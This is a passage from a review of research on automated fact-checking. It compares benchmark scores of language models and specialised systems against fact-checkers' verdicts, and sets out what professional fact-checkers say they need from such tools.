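Two of the nine came from the 2025 AVeriTeC campaign: AIC CTU, the winner, and SANCTUARY, described in the paper as the runner-up (HUMANE was second in the campaign's own results). The others included two sizes of the 2024 language model Llama 3.1 and some much simpler methods. One of these uses only the claim, without any evidence. It counts the claim's words, gives more weight to unusual ones, and uses logistic regression to learn how strongly each word points to each verdict.

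These are the macro-F1 scores for seven of the set-ups:

| System | Reads evidence? | AVeriTeC | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Word counts | No | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Longformer | No | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
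| SANCTUARY | Yes | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| AIC CTU | Yes | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

SANCTUARY scores highest on three datasets, although its lead on Climate-FEVER is negligible. On ClimateCheck, it scores slightly below random guessing and about half as high as the method based on word counts.

The ranking of the two campaign systems also depends on the measure. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY gets 71% of verdicts right and AIC CTU 61%. But when a correct verdict counts only if its evidence is adequate, AIC CTU leads by 0.54 to 0.22. Usmanova and colleagues judged the evidence by word overlap, the method that had almost no relationship with human ratings in 2024, so this lead only weakly suggests that AIC CTU's evidence was better.

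No search method was best everywhere either. On SciFact, AIC CTU found 73% of the gold documents in its first five results, compared with 22% for simple word matching. On AVeriTeC, word matching did better, finding 13% compared with AIC CTU's 7%. No system found more than 12% on ClimateCheck.

### How evidence can make a verdict worse

To separate bad searching from bad judgement, the researchers gave the same Llama models no evidence, the documents that a word-matching search had found, or the gold evidence. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

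| Change | Model | AVeriTeC | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no evidence to retrieved evidence | Llama 8B | +21.6 | +0.3 | +3.9 | −24.4 |
| | Llama 70B | +6.8 | +0.3 | +20.1 | −19.4 |
| From retrieved evidence to gold evidence | Llama 8B | +16 | +19 | +20 | +14 |
| | Llama 70B | +14 | +18 | +22 | +15 |

Retrieved evidence can be worse than none because a model told to rely on it may abandon a correct first guess. If the documents are irrelevant, the model can reasonably answer "not enough evidence", but that doesn't match the gold verdict. Nearly relevant documents can do more harm. One AVeriTeC claim said a vaccine candidate had reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search found a figure of 70% from a different part of the trial, and the system answered "refuted", although the claim was supported.

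Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, produced this effect on purpose. Shah gave Llama 3.1 8B published fact-checks of 190 English claims, nearly all of them false, after removing the sentences that revealed the verdict. The model answered "refuted", the only answer that counted as correct, for 80% of the claims. Deleting some of the most relevant sentences lowered this to 56%, and altering details in them instead lowered it to 22%. The model may have read the altered text correctly but erred in relying on it, whereas a fact-checker would normally compare the text with another source.

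Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. The gains from gold evidence support this for three of the datasets. But AVeriTeC's annotators worked from the published fact-checks, so their gold evidence reflects decisions about what to look for, and a better search engine would not reproduce all of those decisions.

On ClimateCheck, switching from no evidence to retrieved evidence hurts the Llama models more than switching from retrieved to gold evidence helps them. This suggests that they would do worse with gold evidence than with none, so poor retrieval can't be the whole explanation. That is only an estimate, because the two comparisons used slightly different search methods.

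### How far to trust the ClimateCheck result

The paper's figures for systems that read evidence on ClimateCheck are inconsistent. Macro-F1 should be the average of the F1 values for each verdict, which the paper also lists. SANCTUARY's values are 0.71, 0.45 and 0.37, which average 0.51, but its reported macro-F1 is 0.31. Its AVeriTeC score on ClimateCheck is 0.46, although its accuracy is only 37%. This is impossible if both were measured on the same claims, because a claim only adds to the AVeriTeC score if its verdict is correct. The figures may come from different sets of test claims.

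If the higher figures are right, SANCTUARY still does worse than the word counts, but its score falls by 0.19 between SciFact and ClimateCheck instead of 0.39. Llama 70B would do better with evidence (a macro-F1 of 0.50) than without it (0.45), but Llama 8B would still do worse with evidence.

The word-count model also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on each dataset in turn, while the two campaign systems had no such training. This advantage may be larger than it looks, because some claims may have appeared in both the training and test data, which would let the model recognise them by their words. The researchers say they removed duplicate claims, but they report 7,675 claims in Climate-FEVER, which is the number of claim-sentence pairs, and 3,199 in ClimateCheck, which has only 958 distinct claims even in its enlarged 2026 version. These totals suggest that they divided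 pairs, rather than distinct claims, between training and testing.

AIC CTU's developers designed its search for AVeriTeC's knowledge store, and Usmanova and colleagues think the method does not scale to 394,000 abstracts. Both campaign systems also had to fit on one small graphics processor, so they don't represent the best systems available in 2026.

Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the labels. Two Claude models reviewed 40 errors from across the datasets, and each attributed 38% of them to annotation mistakes or debatable cases. The exact share is unreliable because the reviewers were language models and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.55). Usmanova and colleagues advise against treating differences of less than about five points as meaningful.

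Systems designed for ClimateCheck do much better at finding its gold abstracts. The winning team in *The ClimateCheck Shared Task* (Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm, 2025) found 66% of the relevant abstracts in its first ten results. In the next campaign, described in *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026), the best system found 44% in its first five. Both teams searched much as the organisers had when choosing abstracts to annotate, using word matching and then a neural model to reorder the results. This probably helped them find the gold abstracts.

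A low score can therefore mean that a system found good abstracts that nobody had labelled. In 2026, the team that came last in retrieval scored best when the organisers used a version of Ev2R to rate unlabelled abstracts. But that measure uses only the highest-rated abstract for each claim, and this team had more chances to score well because it had about four unlabelled abstracts per claim, while most others had about two.

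### The same test with a stronger model

In an appendix, Usmanova and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than Llama 3.1. They also let it search a second time when it was unsure. These are the numbers of correct verdicts:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81%) | 38 (69%) |
| One search | 24 (38%) | 33 (60%) |
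| Second search if needed | 30 (48%) | 31 (56%) |
| Gold evidence | 55 (87%) | 39 (71%) |

The samples are small, but the gap on AVeriTeC between one search and gold evidence is too large to be chance. A stronger model evidently does not make up for a poor search. Retrieved evidence had improved Llama's results on AVeriTeC, but Claude got 27 fewer claims right with it. One likely reason is that Claude followed its instructions more strictly and answered "not enough evidence" when the three passages it received were inadequate, in which case much of the loss is sensible caution.

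The result doesn't mean a newsroom tool should skip the search. AVeriTeC's claims are several years old, so Claude's training data may include many of the fact-checks. Rothermel and colleagues found that models do worse on claims published after their knowledge cutoff, so Claude would probably get fewer new claims right without evidence.

Word matching with at most one repeat is also a crude way to search. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write its own queries, choose which pages to open and decide when to stop. It could make up to 30 searches or page visits per claim, and it averaged 70% accuracy on six datasets with fact-checking sites and later pages blocked. Its training claims came from AVeriTeC, SciFact and QuanTemp++, so its average across general, scientific, numerical and recent claims only partly measures transfer.

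### What a system learns from its training data

Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, found a case where transfer failed in one direction and worked in the other. Kumar trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on 1,008 examples from either SciFact or HealthVer, which both check health claims against research papers:

| Training data | Macro-F1 on SciFact | Macro-F1 on HealthVer |
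|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| HealthVer | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The model trained on SciFact had learned a shortcut. Kumar gave it only the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, and SciFact claims labelled "not enough info" have none, so the model could identify all of them by the missing text. HealthVer includes text for claims with this label, so the shortcut failed there, and the model's F1 for the label fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

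HealthVer is also harder in general. GPT-4o, which had no training on either dataset, scored 0.86 on SciFact and 0.53 on HealthVer, so part of Mistral's drop would have happened even without the shortcut. Giving the model whole abstracts would have removed the empty space, so the problem comes partly from how researchers prepare SciFact.

A model trained on artificial claims can still do well on other datasets. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a model trained on FEVER to depend on the evidence it is given. The model reached 89% accuracy on SciFact and 75% on Climate-FEVER, where Diggelmann and colleagues' system had reached 38.8% in 2020. Its accuracy on both datasets fell almost to zero after about two rounds of removing evidence, so it was probably not guessing from the claims' wording.

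### The same claim in another language

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, used the same 1,500 claims in eight languages so that differences between claims would not distort the comparison. They asked eight open models of different sizes to judge each claim from memory and measured how reliably each model rated true claims above false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model did better in English than its average across the other languages. The gap was 0.05 across all the models but much larger for the smallest ones. Llama-3B scored 0.86 in English and 0.52 in Arabic.

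The model's internal activity still contained much of the missing information. A simple classifier using this activity separated true from false Arabic claims with a score of 0.87. When Ahmad and colleagues adjusted the activity to resemble the pattern for English, without retraining the model, the model's own Arabic score rose to 0.84. A low score in one language therefore doesn't always mean that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

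Translating claims into English can close part of the gap when a model also has evidence to read. In Shah's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B got 25% of Greek claims and 18% of Romanian claims right. When the claims were machine-translated into English, it got 64% and 51% right. Shah tested two small models from 2024, and larger ones would probably show a narrower gap, as they did in Ahmad and colleagues' test. But small open models are the ones a newsroom with little money can run on its own computers, and an English score would badly overstate how well Llama 3.1 8B works in Greek.

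## How close do language models come to fact-checkers' verdicts?

Researchers designed most of the systems described so far for a particular dataset or campaign, but many people ask a general chatbot whether something is true. Several studies have therefore given ordinary language models claims that fact-checkers had already rated and compared the answers with the published verdicts. The scores range from no better than guessing to about 0.9 and depend heavily on what the model could read before it answered.

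### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's ratings

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 models on about 6,100 claims drawn from PolitiFact's archive for 2007 to October 2024. The models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, date from 2024 and early 2025. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, then chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answered that it did not have enough information.

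Standard models working from memory had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Guessing at random among six ratings would score at most 0.17, so the weakest models were no better than chance. Part of the reason may be that models sometimes answered that they had insufficient information. PolitiFact has no such rating, so the usual calculation of F1 counts that answer as a miss.

Matching PolitiFact's six ratings is also a severe test. According to DeVerna and colleagues, Hoes and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when they merged the ratings into true and false. With all six ratings, it correctly labelled only 10% of the True claims and 47% of the Mostly True ones. Answering Mostly True for a True claim counts as wrong, although two fact-checking organisations can also differ by one rating.

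The researchers then tried reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, as well as models with web search and models that received summaries of PolitiFact's own articles:

| What changed | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, average where it helped | +0.06 |
| Reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.03 |
| Web search, GPT-4o | +0.50 |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini | +0.35 |
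| PolitiFact summaries, GPT-4o mini | +0.66 |
| PolitiFact summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | +0.26 |
| PolitiFact summaries in addition to web search, GPT-4o | +0.16 |

DeVerna and colleagues describe the benefit of web search as moderate, but it varied greatly between companies. OpenAI's models improved a lot with search, while Google's did worse. The Google models seem to have hardly used their search results. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in only 14 of its roughly 6,100 answers.

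GPT-4o's improvement is hard to interpret because PolitiFact's verdicts were online. The model linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim it was checking in 46% of all its answers, and in 72% of the answers that contained any link. It may have used other evidence too, but a test that allows open web search on old claims can't show whether the model checked a claim or looked up its rating.

The sites that OpenAI's models cited mostly had high reliability ratings. They also leaned left, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. A site counted as left-leaning if Democrats shared links to it on Twitter more than Republicans did between 2011 and 2022, so the label describes its audience, not its accuracy. A newsroom that wants readers of both parties to trust its checks might still want to review which sites a model cites.

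### What the score of 0.90 measures

Models scored highest when they were given summaries of PolitiFact articles. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 of these articles, and a search program gave each model the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim. With nine summaries, GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.90 and DeepSeek-V3 0.89.

Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 96% of the claims the right summary was among the first three. For Mitch Daniels's claim about interest on the debt, the model would have received a summary of Graves's article followed by the rating "False". To give the same verdict, it only had to match the article to the claim and copy the rating.

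DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. The experiment can't establish that, because the summaries given to the models included PolitiFact's ratings. Removing the ratings would have tested whether a model can reach PolitiFact's verdict from PolitiFact's evidence. Removing the matching article as well would have shown what a model can do with earlier checks of related claims, which is roughly what Graves had when he started from Rand Paul's rating.

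The result is still useful for a newsroom that wants to answer readers' questions about rumours it has already checked. There, the model should repeat the published rating, and a score of 0.90 suggests that it usually would. Model size matters even for this simple job. Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on modest hardware, stayed below 0.6 with the same summaries.

### Fewer labels, more recent events

Merging the ratings into two labels did not make the 2024 models reliable. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, tested seven models on about 6,000 claims labelled true or false. More than 4,000 of the claims came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and the rest included general knowledge. The models could also answer "unknown". These are the macro-F1 scores for four of them:

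| Model | All claims | Claims about events | "Unknown" answers about events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.63 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.69 | 0.56 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.49 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.43 | 36% |

Claims about events, such as those in news reports and official statements, are the closest to a fact-checker's daily work. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers on these claims had a correlation of −0.001 with the labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

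The overall scores are inflated. All seven models scored higher on the whole dataset than on any of its three parts (general knowledge, rumours and events). This can happen when one part contains mostly true claims and another mostly false ones. A model can then raise its overall score by distinguishing rumours from textbook-style sentences, even if it can't distinguish true rumours from false ones.

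Models from late 2025 and early 2026 did much better, provided they could search. In VeriTaS, their quarterly dataset, Rothermel and colleagues divided the scale from "false or misleading" to "acceptable" into three broad verdicts and, separately, into seven steps, which is closer to PolitiFact's six ratings. The table gives the share of correct answers on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, after all the models' training data ended:

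| Model | Three verdicts, from memory | Three verdicts, with search | Seven steps, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.2% | 87.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 69.8% | 86.7% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 45.3% | 59.6% | 38.4% |

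Given the gap between GPT-4o and the leaders, the older models' low scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Gemma 4 came within about three points of the best result and is small enough for an organisation to run on its own equipment.

Choosing the exact step on the seven-step scale remained difficult, but the gold scores are also less certain at that level. Human annotators nearly always agreed with the dataset on the broad verdict, but their scores fell in the same step as the dataset's only 69% of the time. When a model's score is one step away from the gold score, it is often unclear which is right.

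GPT-5.2 also helped to label the dataset, which allows a rough comparison between reading a fact-check and doing one. Its broad verdicts matched the human annotators' for 95.7% of 207 claims when it had the published article. When it had to search for evidence itself, it matched the gold verdict for 77.1% of the claims from early 2026. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two sets of claims differ, but the PolitiFact experiment also found a gap in this direction.

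A newsroom choosing between these models would also have to weigh how often they are wrong against how far off they are. Gemini 3 Flash gave more correct verdicts than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a higher mean squared error, so its mistakes must have been more extreme on average. Rothermel and colleagues equate Claude's error of 0.18 with one completely reversed verdict among 22 otherwise perfect ones. They suggest 0.1 as a reasonable standard for fact-checking, which no model met.

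Many of the models also called claims false too often. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.64 on acceptable claims and 0.13 on false or misleading ones. This bias would be hard to see on AVeriTeC's newest test claims, because two thirds of them are refuted. It is visible here because half of the claims are acceptable. However, most of the acceptable claims are corrected versions of false ones, and no fact-checker rated the corrections.

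Adding a specialised fact-checking system to a strong model did not help. The researchers tested two such systems, DEFAME and Loki, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. DEFAME got 88.3% of the broad verdicts right, slightly less than Claude with an ordinary search tool. Loki got 52.0%, because it rejected nearly every claim, including the acceptable ones. Both systems date from 2025 and may include steps that only older, weaker models needed.

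### Claims less than a day old

Even a quarterly dataset contains only claims that somebody has finished checking. By then, researchers know that those claims could be settled, and the web may contain articles that settle them. A fact-checker who picks up a claim on the day it appears doesn't know whether useful evidence exists yet. The only way to test a system under those conditions is to run it that day and have people judge the claim at the same time.

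In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) compared the verdicts of their system, RealTiCheck, with those of seven professional fact-checkers they hired. Over six days, the fact-checkers judged 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time.

RealTiCheck searches the web for news about a claim and uses language models to work out whether each article supports it. The user sets the share of articles that must support the claim for the verdict to be "supported". If four out of ten relevant articles support the claim, the verdict is "supported" with a threshold of 25% but "not supported" with a threshold of 75%. In tests on existing datasets, Arya and colleagues found that a simple majority vote, which corresponds to a threshold of about 50%, often gave worse results than other settings.

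The choice of articles also mattered. On those datasets, using only mainstream news raised macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. The complete system reached 0.81.

On the fresh claims, fact-checkers agreed with 88% of the system's "supported" verdicts at the 75% threshold (a precision of 0.88). The 25% threshold gave the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83. Arya and colleagues suggest a high threshold for routine work, where false alarms waste time, and a lower one for major events, where missing something is worse.

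These results are encouraging for claims with no published fact-check to copy, but they all concern the "supported" verdict. If about 70% of the claims were supported, a system could have scored close to 0.83 by calling every claim supported. Fact-checkers mostly look for falsehoods, so they would care more about how many unsupported claims a system catches and how many supported ones it wrongly flags.

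"Not supported" also covers both claims that news reports contradict and claims that have no news coverage yet, which a newsroom would treat differently. A witness's post that a bridge has collapsed can be true but unsupported because no reporter has arrived. Counting articles can also make a false claim look well supported when the articles aren't independent, since nine outlets that reprint one agency's mistake look like nine pieces of evidence.

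The fact-checkers disagreed on some claims, as expected when the evidence is a few hours old. On the claims where they were unanimous, RealTiCheck's F1 for "supported" was 0.87, so the system seems to have had somewhat more trouble with the claims they disagreed on. Some of its mistakes may be reasonable readings of thin evidence, and some of the fact-checkers' verdicts may have changed a few days later, as happened with the rumour about DMX's vaccination. Judging the same 174 claims again after a month would show whether the system or the fact-checkers had been closer to the eventual answer.

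### Chatbots that answer under a post

On the social network X, people already get verdicts on new claims by asking its chatbot, Grok, in a reply to a post. X also has Community Notes, where registered volunteers write corrections. A correction appears under a post once enough contributors with different views rate it helpful. Two studies from 2026 compared where Grok and the volunteers were active.

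*Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about, mostly to verify something or get context. Only 7,745, or 11%, overlapped with Community Notes. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 29,294 posts and found that 84% had no note of any kind. A note was on display on 968 posts when the researchers collected the data, and only 55 of those notes were visible before anyone asked Grok about the post.

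For most of these posts, Grok answered before any note appeared, and often no note ever did. This is evidence about Grok's speed and coverage, not its accuracy. Comparing its answers with the notes would help only a little in judging accuracy, because volunteers focus on posts they consider misleading, and only a small selection of the notes they write is displayed.

The posts also differ from the claims in fact-checkers' archives. In *Fact-check?*, posts that Grok judged true received about half of all likes, and 27% of volunteers' notes on the queried posts confirmed the post's claims. Grok's judgements may be wrong, but if the real share is near half, people often ask about things that are true. A chatbot that answers "false" too often, as several models did on VeriTaS, would then mislead many of them, and a test on AVeriTeC or PolitiFact claims would understate the problem.

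To measure accuracy, researchers could take a random sample of these posts and have fact-checkers judge them without seeing Grok's answers. That would cost more than reusing published ratings, but it would include the accurate posts that fact-checkers usually skip.

### An agent that works overnight

An agent goes further than a chatbot with a search tool because it decides what to look up next and can continue for hours. In November 2026, Mike Caulfield, who has been building automated fact-checkers for eight years, ran a new one overnight on 82 photos collected from X. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes the results as "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

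One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would not reach shops until June 2005. It concluded that the scene was fabricated. The image also carries SynthID, an invisible watermark for AI-generated pictures, which independently confirms the conclusion because the agent could not read it.

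The agent traced a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red floral dress to the original, a 2023 film-set photograph that shows him in a T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. It matched the two by the paper in his hand, a truck's taillight and the pattern on a wall. A fact-checker can confirm both findings in a few minutes by opening the links, but might have taken much longer to find the Xbox release date unprompted, or might never have found it.

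These are strong examples of work that verdict scores don't measure. A system could call the Bieber picture false on the grounds that celebrity nostalgia on X is often fake, and still get full marks. The agent gave reasons that a reader can check, but most datasets don't score them.

The run was not designed to measure an error rate. Caulfield built the agent, judged its work and chose which examples to publish. The photos were new, which is better than testing on the couple of hundred examples used to tune the agent, but nobody else checked the same 82 for comparison. With only 82 photos, the agent's long-run error rate could plausibly be almost 4% even if every check had been perfect. Many of the photos were variations on older ones that fact-checkers had already debunked, and Caulfield regards finding those earlier checks as a normal part of the work. The error rate for such photos could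 be much lower than for photos nobody had checked before.

Caulfield says the agent's work still needs human validation but saves hours, and predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a mostly automated process. The examples make the saving in research time plausible, but how much of it remains after someone validates every detail depends on how often the agent is wrong and how easy its mistakes are to spot.

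Measuring that error rate is also difficult because the human verdicts may no longer be more accurate than the system's. *DeepFact* (2026), which studied an agent that checks statements in long research reports, found that experts in the subject were unreliable at labelling those statements. The researchers therefore stopped treating the experts' labels as final. A system that disagrees with a label can present its evidence, and the label changes if that evidence is stronger.

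The same procedure could work for photos like Caulfield's. Fact-checkers would first judge the photos without seeing the agent's output, then review the cases where their verdict differed from the agent's. An agent that found a shop display nobody else had noticed would get credit for it instead of losing a point. The reviewers would have to open the sources themselves, though, because an agent that argued convincingly for a wrong verdict could otherwise persuade them to change the gold verdict.

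## What do fact-checkers need from a tool, and which needs do benchmarks measure?

Caulfield's agent supported its findings with links. In interviews, fact-checkers have asked for that kind of support and been wary of automatic verdicts. They have also described needs that verdict scores don't measure, such as getting a reply from a ministry or transcribing a video in one of India's many languages.

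### Three interview studies

Micallef, Armacost and colleagues (2022), in *True or False*, interviewed 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries, recruited between February 2020 and June 2021. Most worked for independent organisations and the rest for traditional media. Juneja and Mitra (2022), in *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, spoke to 26 people from 16 organisations on four continents in 2020 and 2021. Their sample also included editors, social media managers and people who check a publisher's own articles.

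*Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), the most recent of the three studies, focuses on explanations. In June and July 2024, the researchers interviewed ten fact-checking professionals on five continents. They asked each about a claim they had recently checked, the tools they had used, and what they would want a tool to explain.

These studies use small samples of volunteers, and three of Warren and colleagues' ten interviewees worked in Poland. They also depend on what people say about their work. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) relies on eight interviews because the pandemic prevented a planned observation of British fact-checkers at work. Interviews are a good way to discover a need, but they can't show how common it is or how much time a tool would save.

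The two earlier studies found similar attitudes to automation. Fourteen of Micallef and colleagues' 21 interviewees expressed scepticism about it. Some of Juneja and Mitra's interviewees would accept software that suggests claims to check, where a mistake does little harm, but not software that assigns verdicts. But an editor at The Washington Post estimated that claim alerts from Duke University's system had helped find something to check only about ten times in several years.

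### What they ask for at each stage

Warren and colleagues' interviewees found claims in trending posts and in tips from the public. Tips were especially useful for finding rumours in private WhatsApp groups. The interviewees generally liked tools that suggest claims, and most did not care how the tools worked, since a bad suggestion is easy to ignore. A Nigerian journalist noticed that Full Fact's tool tended to pick out sentences with figures or words like "highest" and "lowest", but cared more about price, as the journalist's organisation could not afford the premium tools. Others avoided paid tools because readers could not use them to repeat a check.

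The fact-checkers were much stricter about sources. They wanted court documents, official statements, original recordings and raw data, and avoided news reports because, as a Ukrainian journalist put it, the media "will provide interpretation". A Polish editor described checking whether a dataset covers the right period, whether anyone has criticised its methods, and how much processing it has undergone since collection. Automated systems often rely on the news articles and Wikipedia pages that these fact-checkers avoid.

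When documents were not enough, the fact-checkers asked people; the Ukrainian journalist, for example, had asked environmental experts whether a number was realistic. Warren and colleagues conclude that a tool should recognise when the available evidence can't settle a claim and explain what is missing, so that the fact-checker knows what to ask an expert.

The interviewees found it harder to describe how they reach a verdict. Some mentioned instinct, but the decision was usually collective. At one Polish organisation, everyone on the team must agree before an article is published. Some organisations write a sentence or two as their verdict instead of choosing a label, which lets them say which part of a claim is wrong.

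Few of the fact-checkers trusted software to reach the verdict, but several used detectors for AI-generated images and audio. These typically return a percentage, and the Polish editor asked what the difference between 65 and 74 was supposed to mean. Another Polish fact-checker wanted the number to come with a reason, for example that the key report came from a scientist with a history of retracted papers. A third wanted to know the exact moments in a video that show signs of manipulation, so that readers could look at them too.

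Fact-checkers try to write articles that let readers repeat the check, down to which website to open and which page to read. Nine of the ten raised this need for replicability. They also wanted each tool to show what it searched for, which sources it opened, and why it chose some over others. An American journalist once followed a link to an explanation of a tool and found a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. The journalist would have preferred to be told that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past year for certain keywords.

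The interviewees said they leave dead ends out of published explanations so that readers can follow the argument. A fact-checker supervising a tool may need to see those dead ends, because an unsuccessful search for official figures could be the best clue about whom to call. The tool would therefore have to produce both a full record for the fact-checker and a clear argument for the reader.

The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation has to reflect how the software actually works. Some would accept a simplified account that they could show to readers. The American journalist worried that the tool might make up its description of its method. A program can easily solve part of this problem by saving the searches it ran and the pages it opened. It is much harder to know whether a language model's explanation for relying on one page over another is accurate, but a fact-checker with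 the full record can open both pages and decide which to trust.

### Opinions from before current models

Some of the complaints were about 2024 models. ChatGPT had given the Ukrainian journalist wrong answers about public figures, and transcription tools did not work with the Nigerian journalist's accent. Newer models may do better at both. Attitudes have probably changed too, at least in some newsrooms. For example, PolitiFact now uses AI in an internal system for rating claims.

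Fact-checkers' demand for sources and repeatable steps is less likely to have changed, because it comes from their duty to readers. PolitiFact would have to list its sources even if a model's verdicts were always right. Interviewees' doubts about accuracy are a poor guide to opinion in late 2026, but their descriptions of what they must publish should still hold.

### What researchers said their systems were for

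Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, studied how researchers expect their work to be used. They took the 100 most cited papers from an online list that accompanies Guo and colleagues' survey. Two team members read the introductions, turning to the abstracts when information was missing, and marked the passages about what each paper does and why. They coded whose statements the system would analyse, who would act on its output, who would own the system, what method it used, how people would apply it, and for what purpose.

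They used these codes to identify each paper's intended uses, and a paper could have more than one. After a first round, they tightened the definitions and coded everything again. Their chance-corrected agreement on the intended uses was 0.76.

In 56% of the papers, the intended use was too vague to assess. One cited example is the FEVER paper, whose introduction describes a growing demand for verification and then presents the dataset without explaining how anyone would use it to meet that demand. LIAR's introduction names neither a user nor a use.

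Papers with a clear purpose often used a method that did not fit it. Of those that aimed to replace professional fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and only 31% included evidence retrieval. A system without retrieval needs someone to supply the evidence or must judge the claim without any. Either way, it does not find evidence, which Warren and colleagues' interviewees considered the central part of the job.

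Other papers proposed giving fact-checkers a score for how likely a claim is to be true, although fact-checkers had told researchers that they doubted the value of such scores. For only 18% of the clearly described uses did the papers cite research on whether the use would work. Some of those citations were weak, such as one to a 2011 paper that only suggested full automation as a topic.

These figures may make the papers look worse than they are. Schlichtkrull and colleagues counted only explicit statements in introductions and abstracts, so they would have missed a discussion of users later in a paper. A dataset can also be useful even if the paper's introduction is vague. The mismatch between aiming to replace fact-checkers and leaving out retrieval is more serious, because it concerns what the systems do, not just how researchers describe them.

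Researchers' aims seem to have become more modest since then. Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, used a system based on Gemini 1.5 Flash to code 102 papers from 2023 and 2024:

| | 100 highly cited papers | 102 papers from 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim to automate fact-checking fully | 22% | 7.8% |
| Aim to assist people who write fact-checks | 18% | 27.5% |
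| Generate justifications | 9% | 21.6% |

The shift is plausible but uncertain. When Chamoun and colleagues tested the system on papers that people had already labelled, its labels for intended use overlapped with the human labels by only about 35%. The samples also differ, with highly cited papers in the first and recent papers in the second. The system also found more papers with vague aims, so the decline of full automation as an aim does not mean that researchers now usually design for a particular user.

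### Needs and measures

Benchmarks, meaning the datasets and shared tasks used to compare systems, measure most of the needs from the interviews only in part:

| Need | Measured? | Closest benchmark | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | In part | AVeriTeC 2025, with a limit of one minute per claim | Collecting documents, waiting for replies, checking the output |
| Primary sources | In part | AVeriTeC; the French and German data from Hüsünbeyi and colleagues | Credit for finding an original record instead of a report about it |
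| Contacting people | None found | – | Knowing whom to ask, and what |
| Local languages | In part | VeriTaS for verdicts, SemEval-2025 Task 7 for claim matching | A separate score for transcribing regional accents |
| Images and video | In part | AVerImaTeC for images, VeriTaS for both | Pointing to the moment or detail that gives a fake away |
| Harm and reach | In part | CheckThat! 2020, on tweets | How far a claim has spread, and among whom |
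| Legal risk | None found | – | Which mistakes could lead to a lawsuit |
| Replicable reasoning | In part | AVeriTeC's evidence score; CheckThat! 2026's citation scores | Whether another person can repeat the check |
| Stated uncertainty and gaps | In part | AVeriTeC's "not enough evidence" verdict; VeriTaS's scale from false to acceptable | The reason for the doubt, and what would resolve it |

Speed is the easiest of these to measure, but the time a computer takes is a small part of the total. A fact-checker in Kyrgyzstan told Micallef and colleagues that the simplest checks take about an hour, most take two or three days, and difficult ones take a month or more. Much of the delay comes from other people. A British fact-checker said press offices could take days just to clarify what a government statistic meant. Most interviewees described dealing with outsiders as one of the main obstacles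 to checking more claims.

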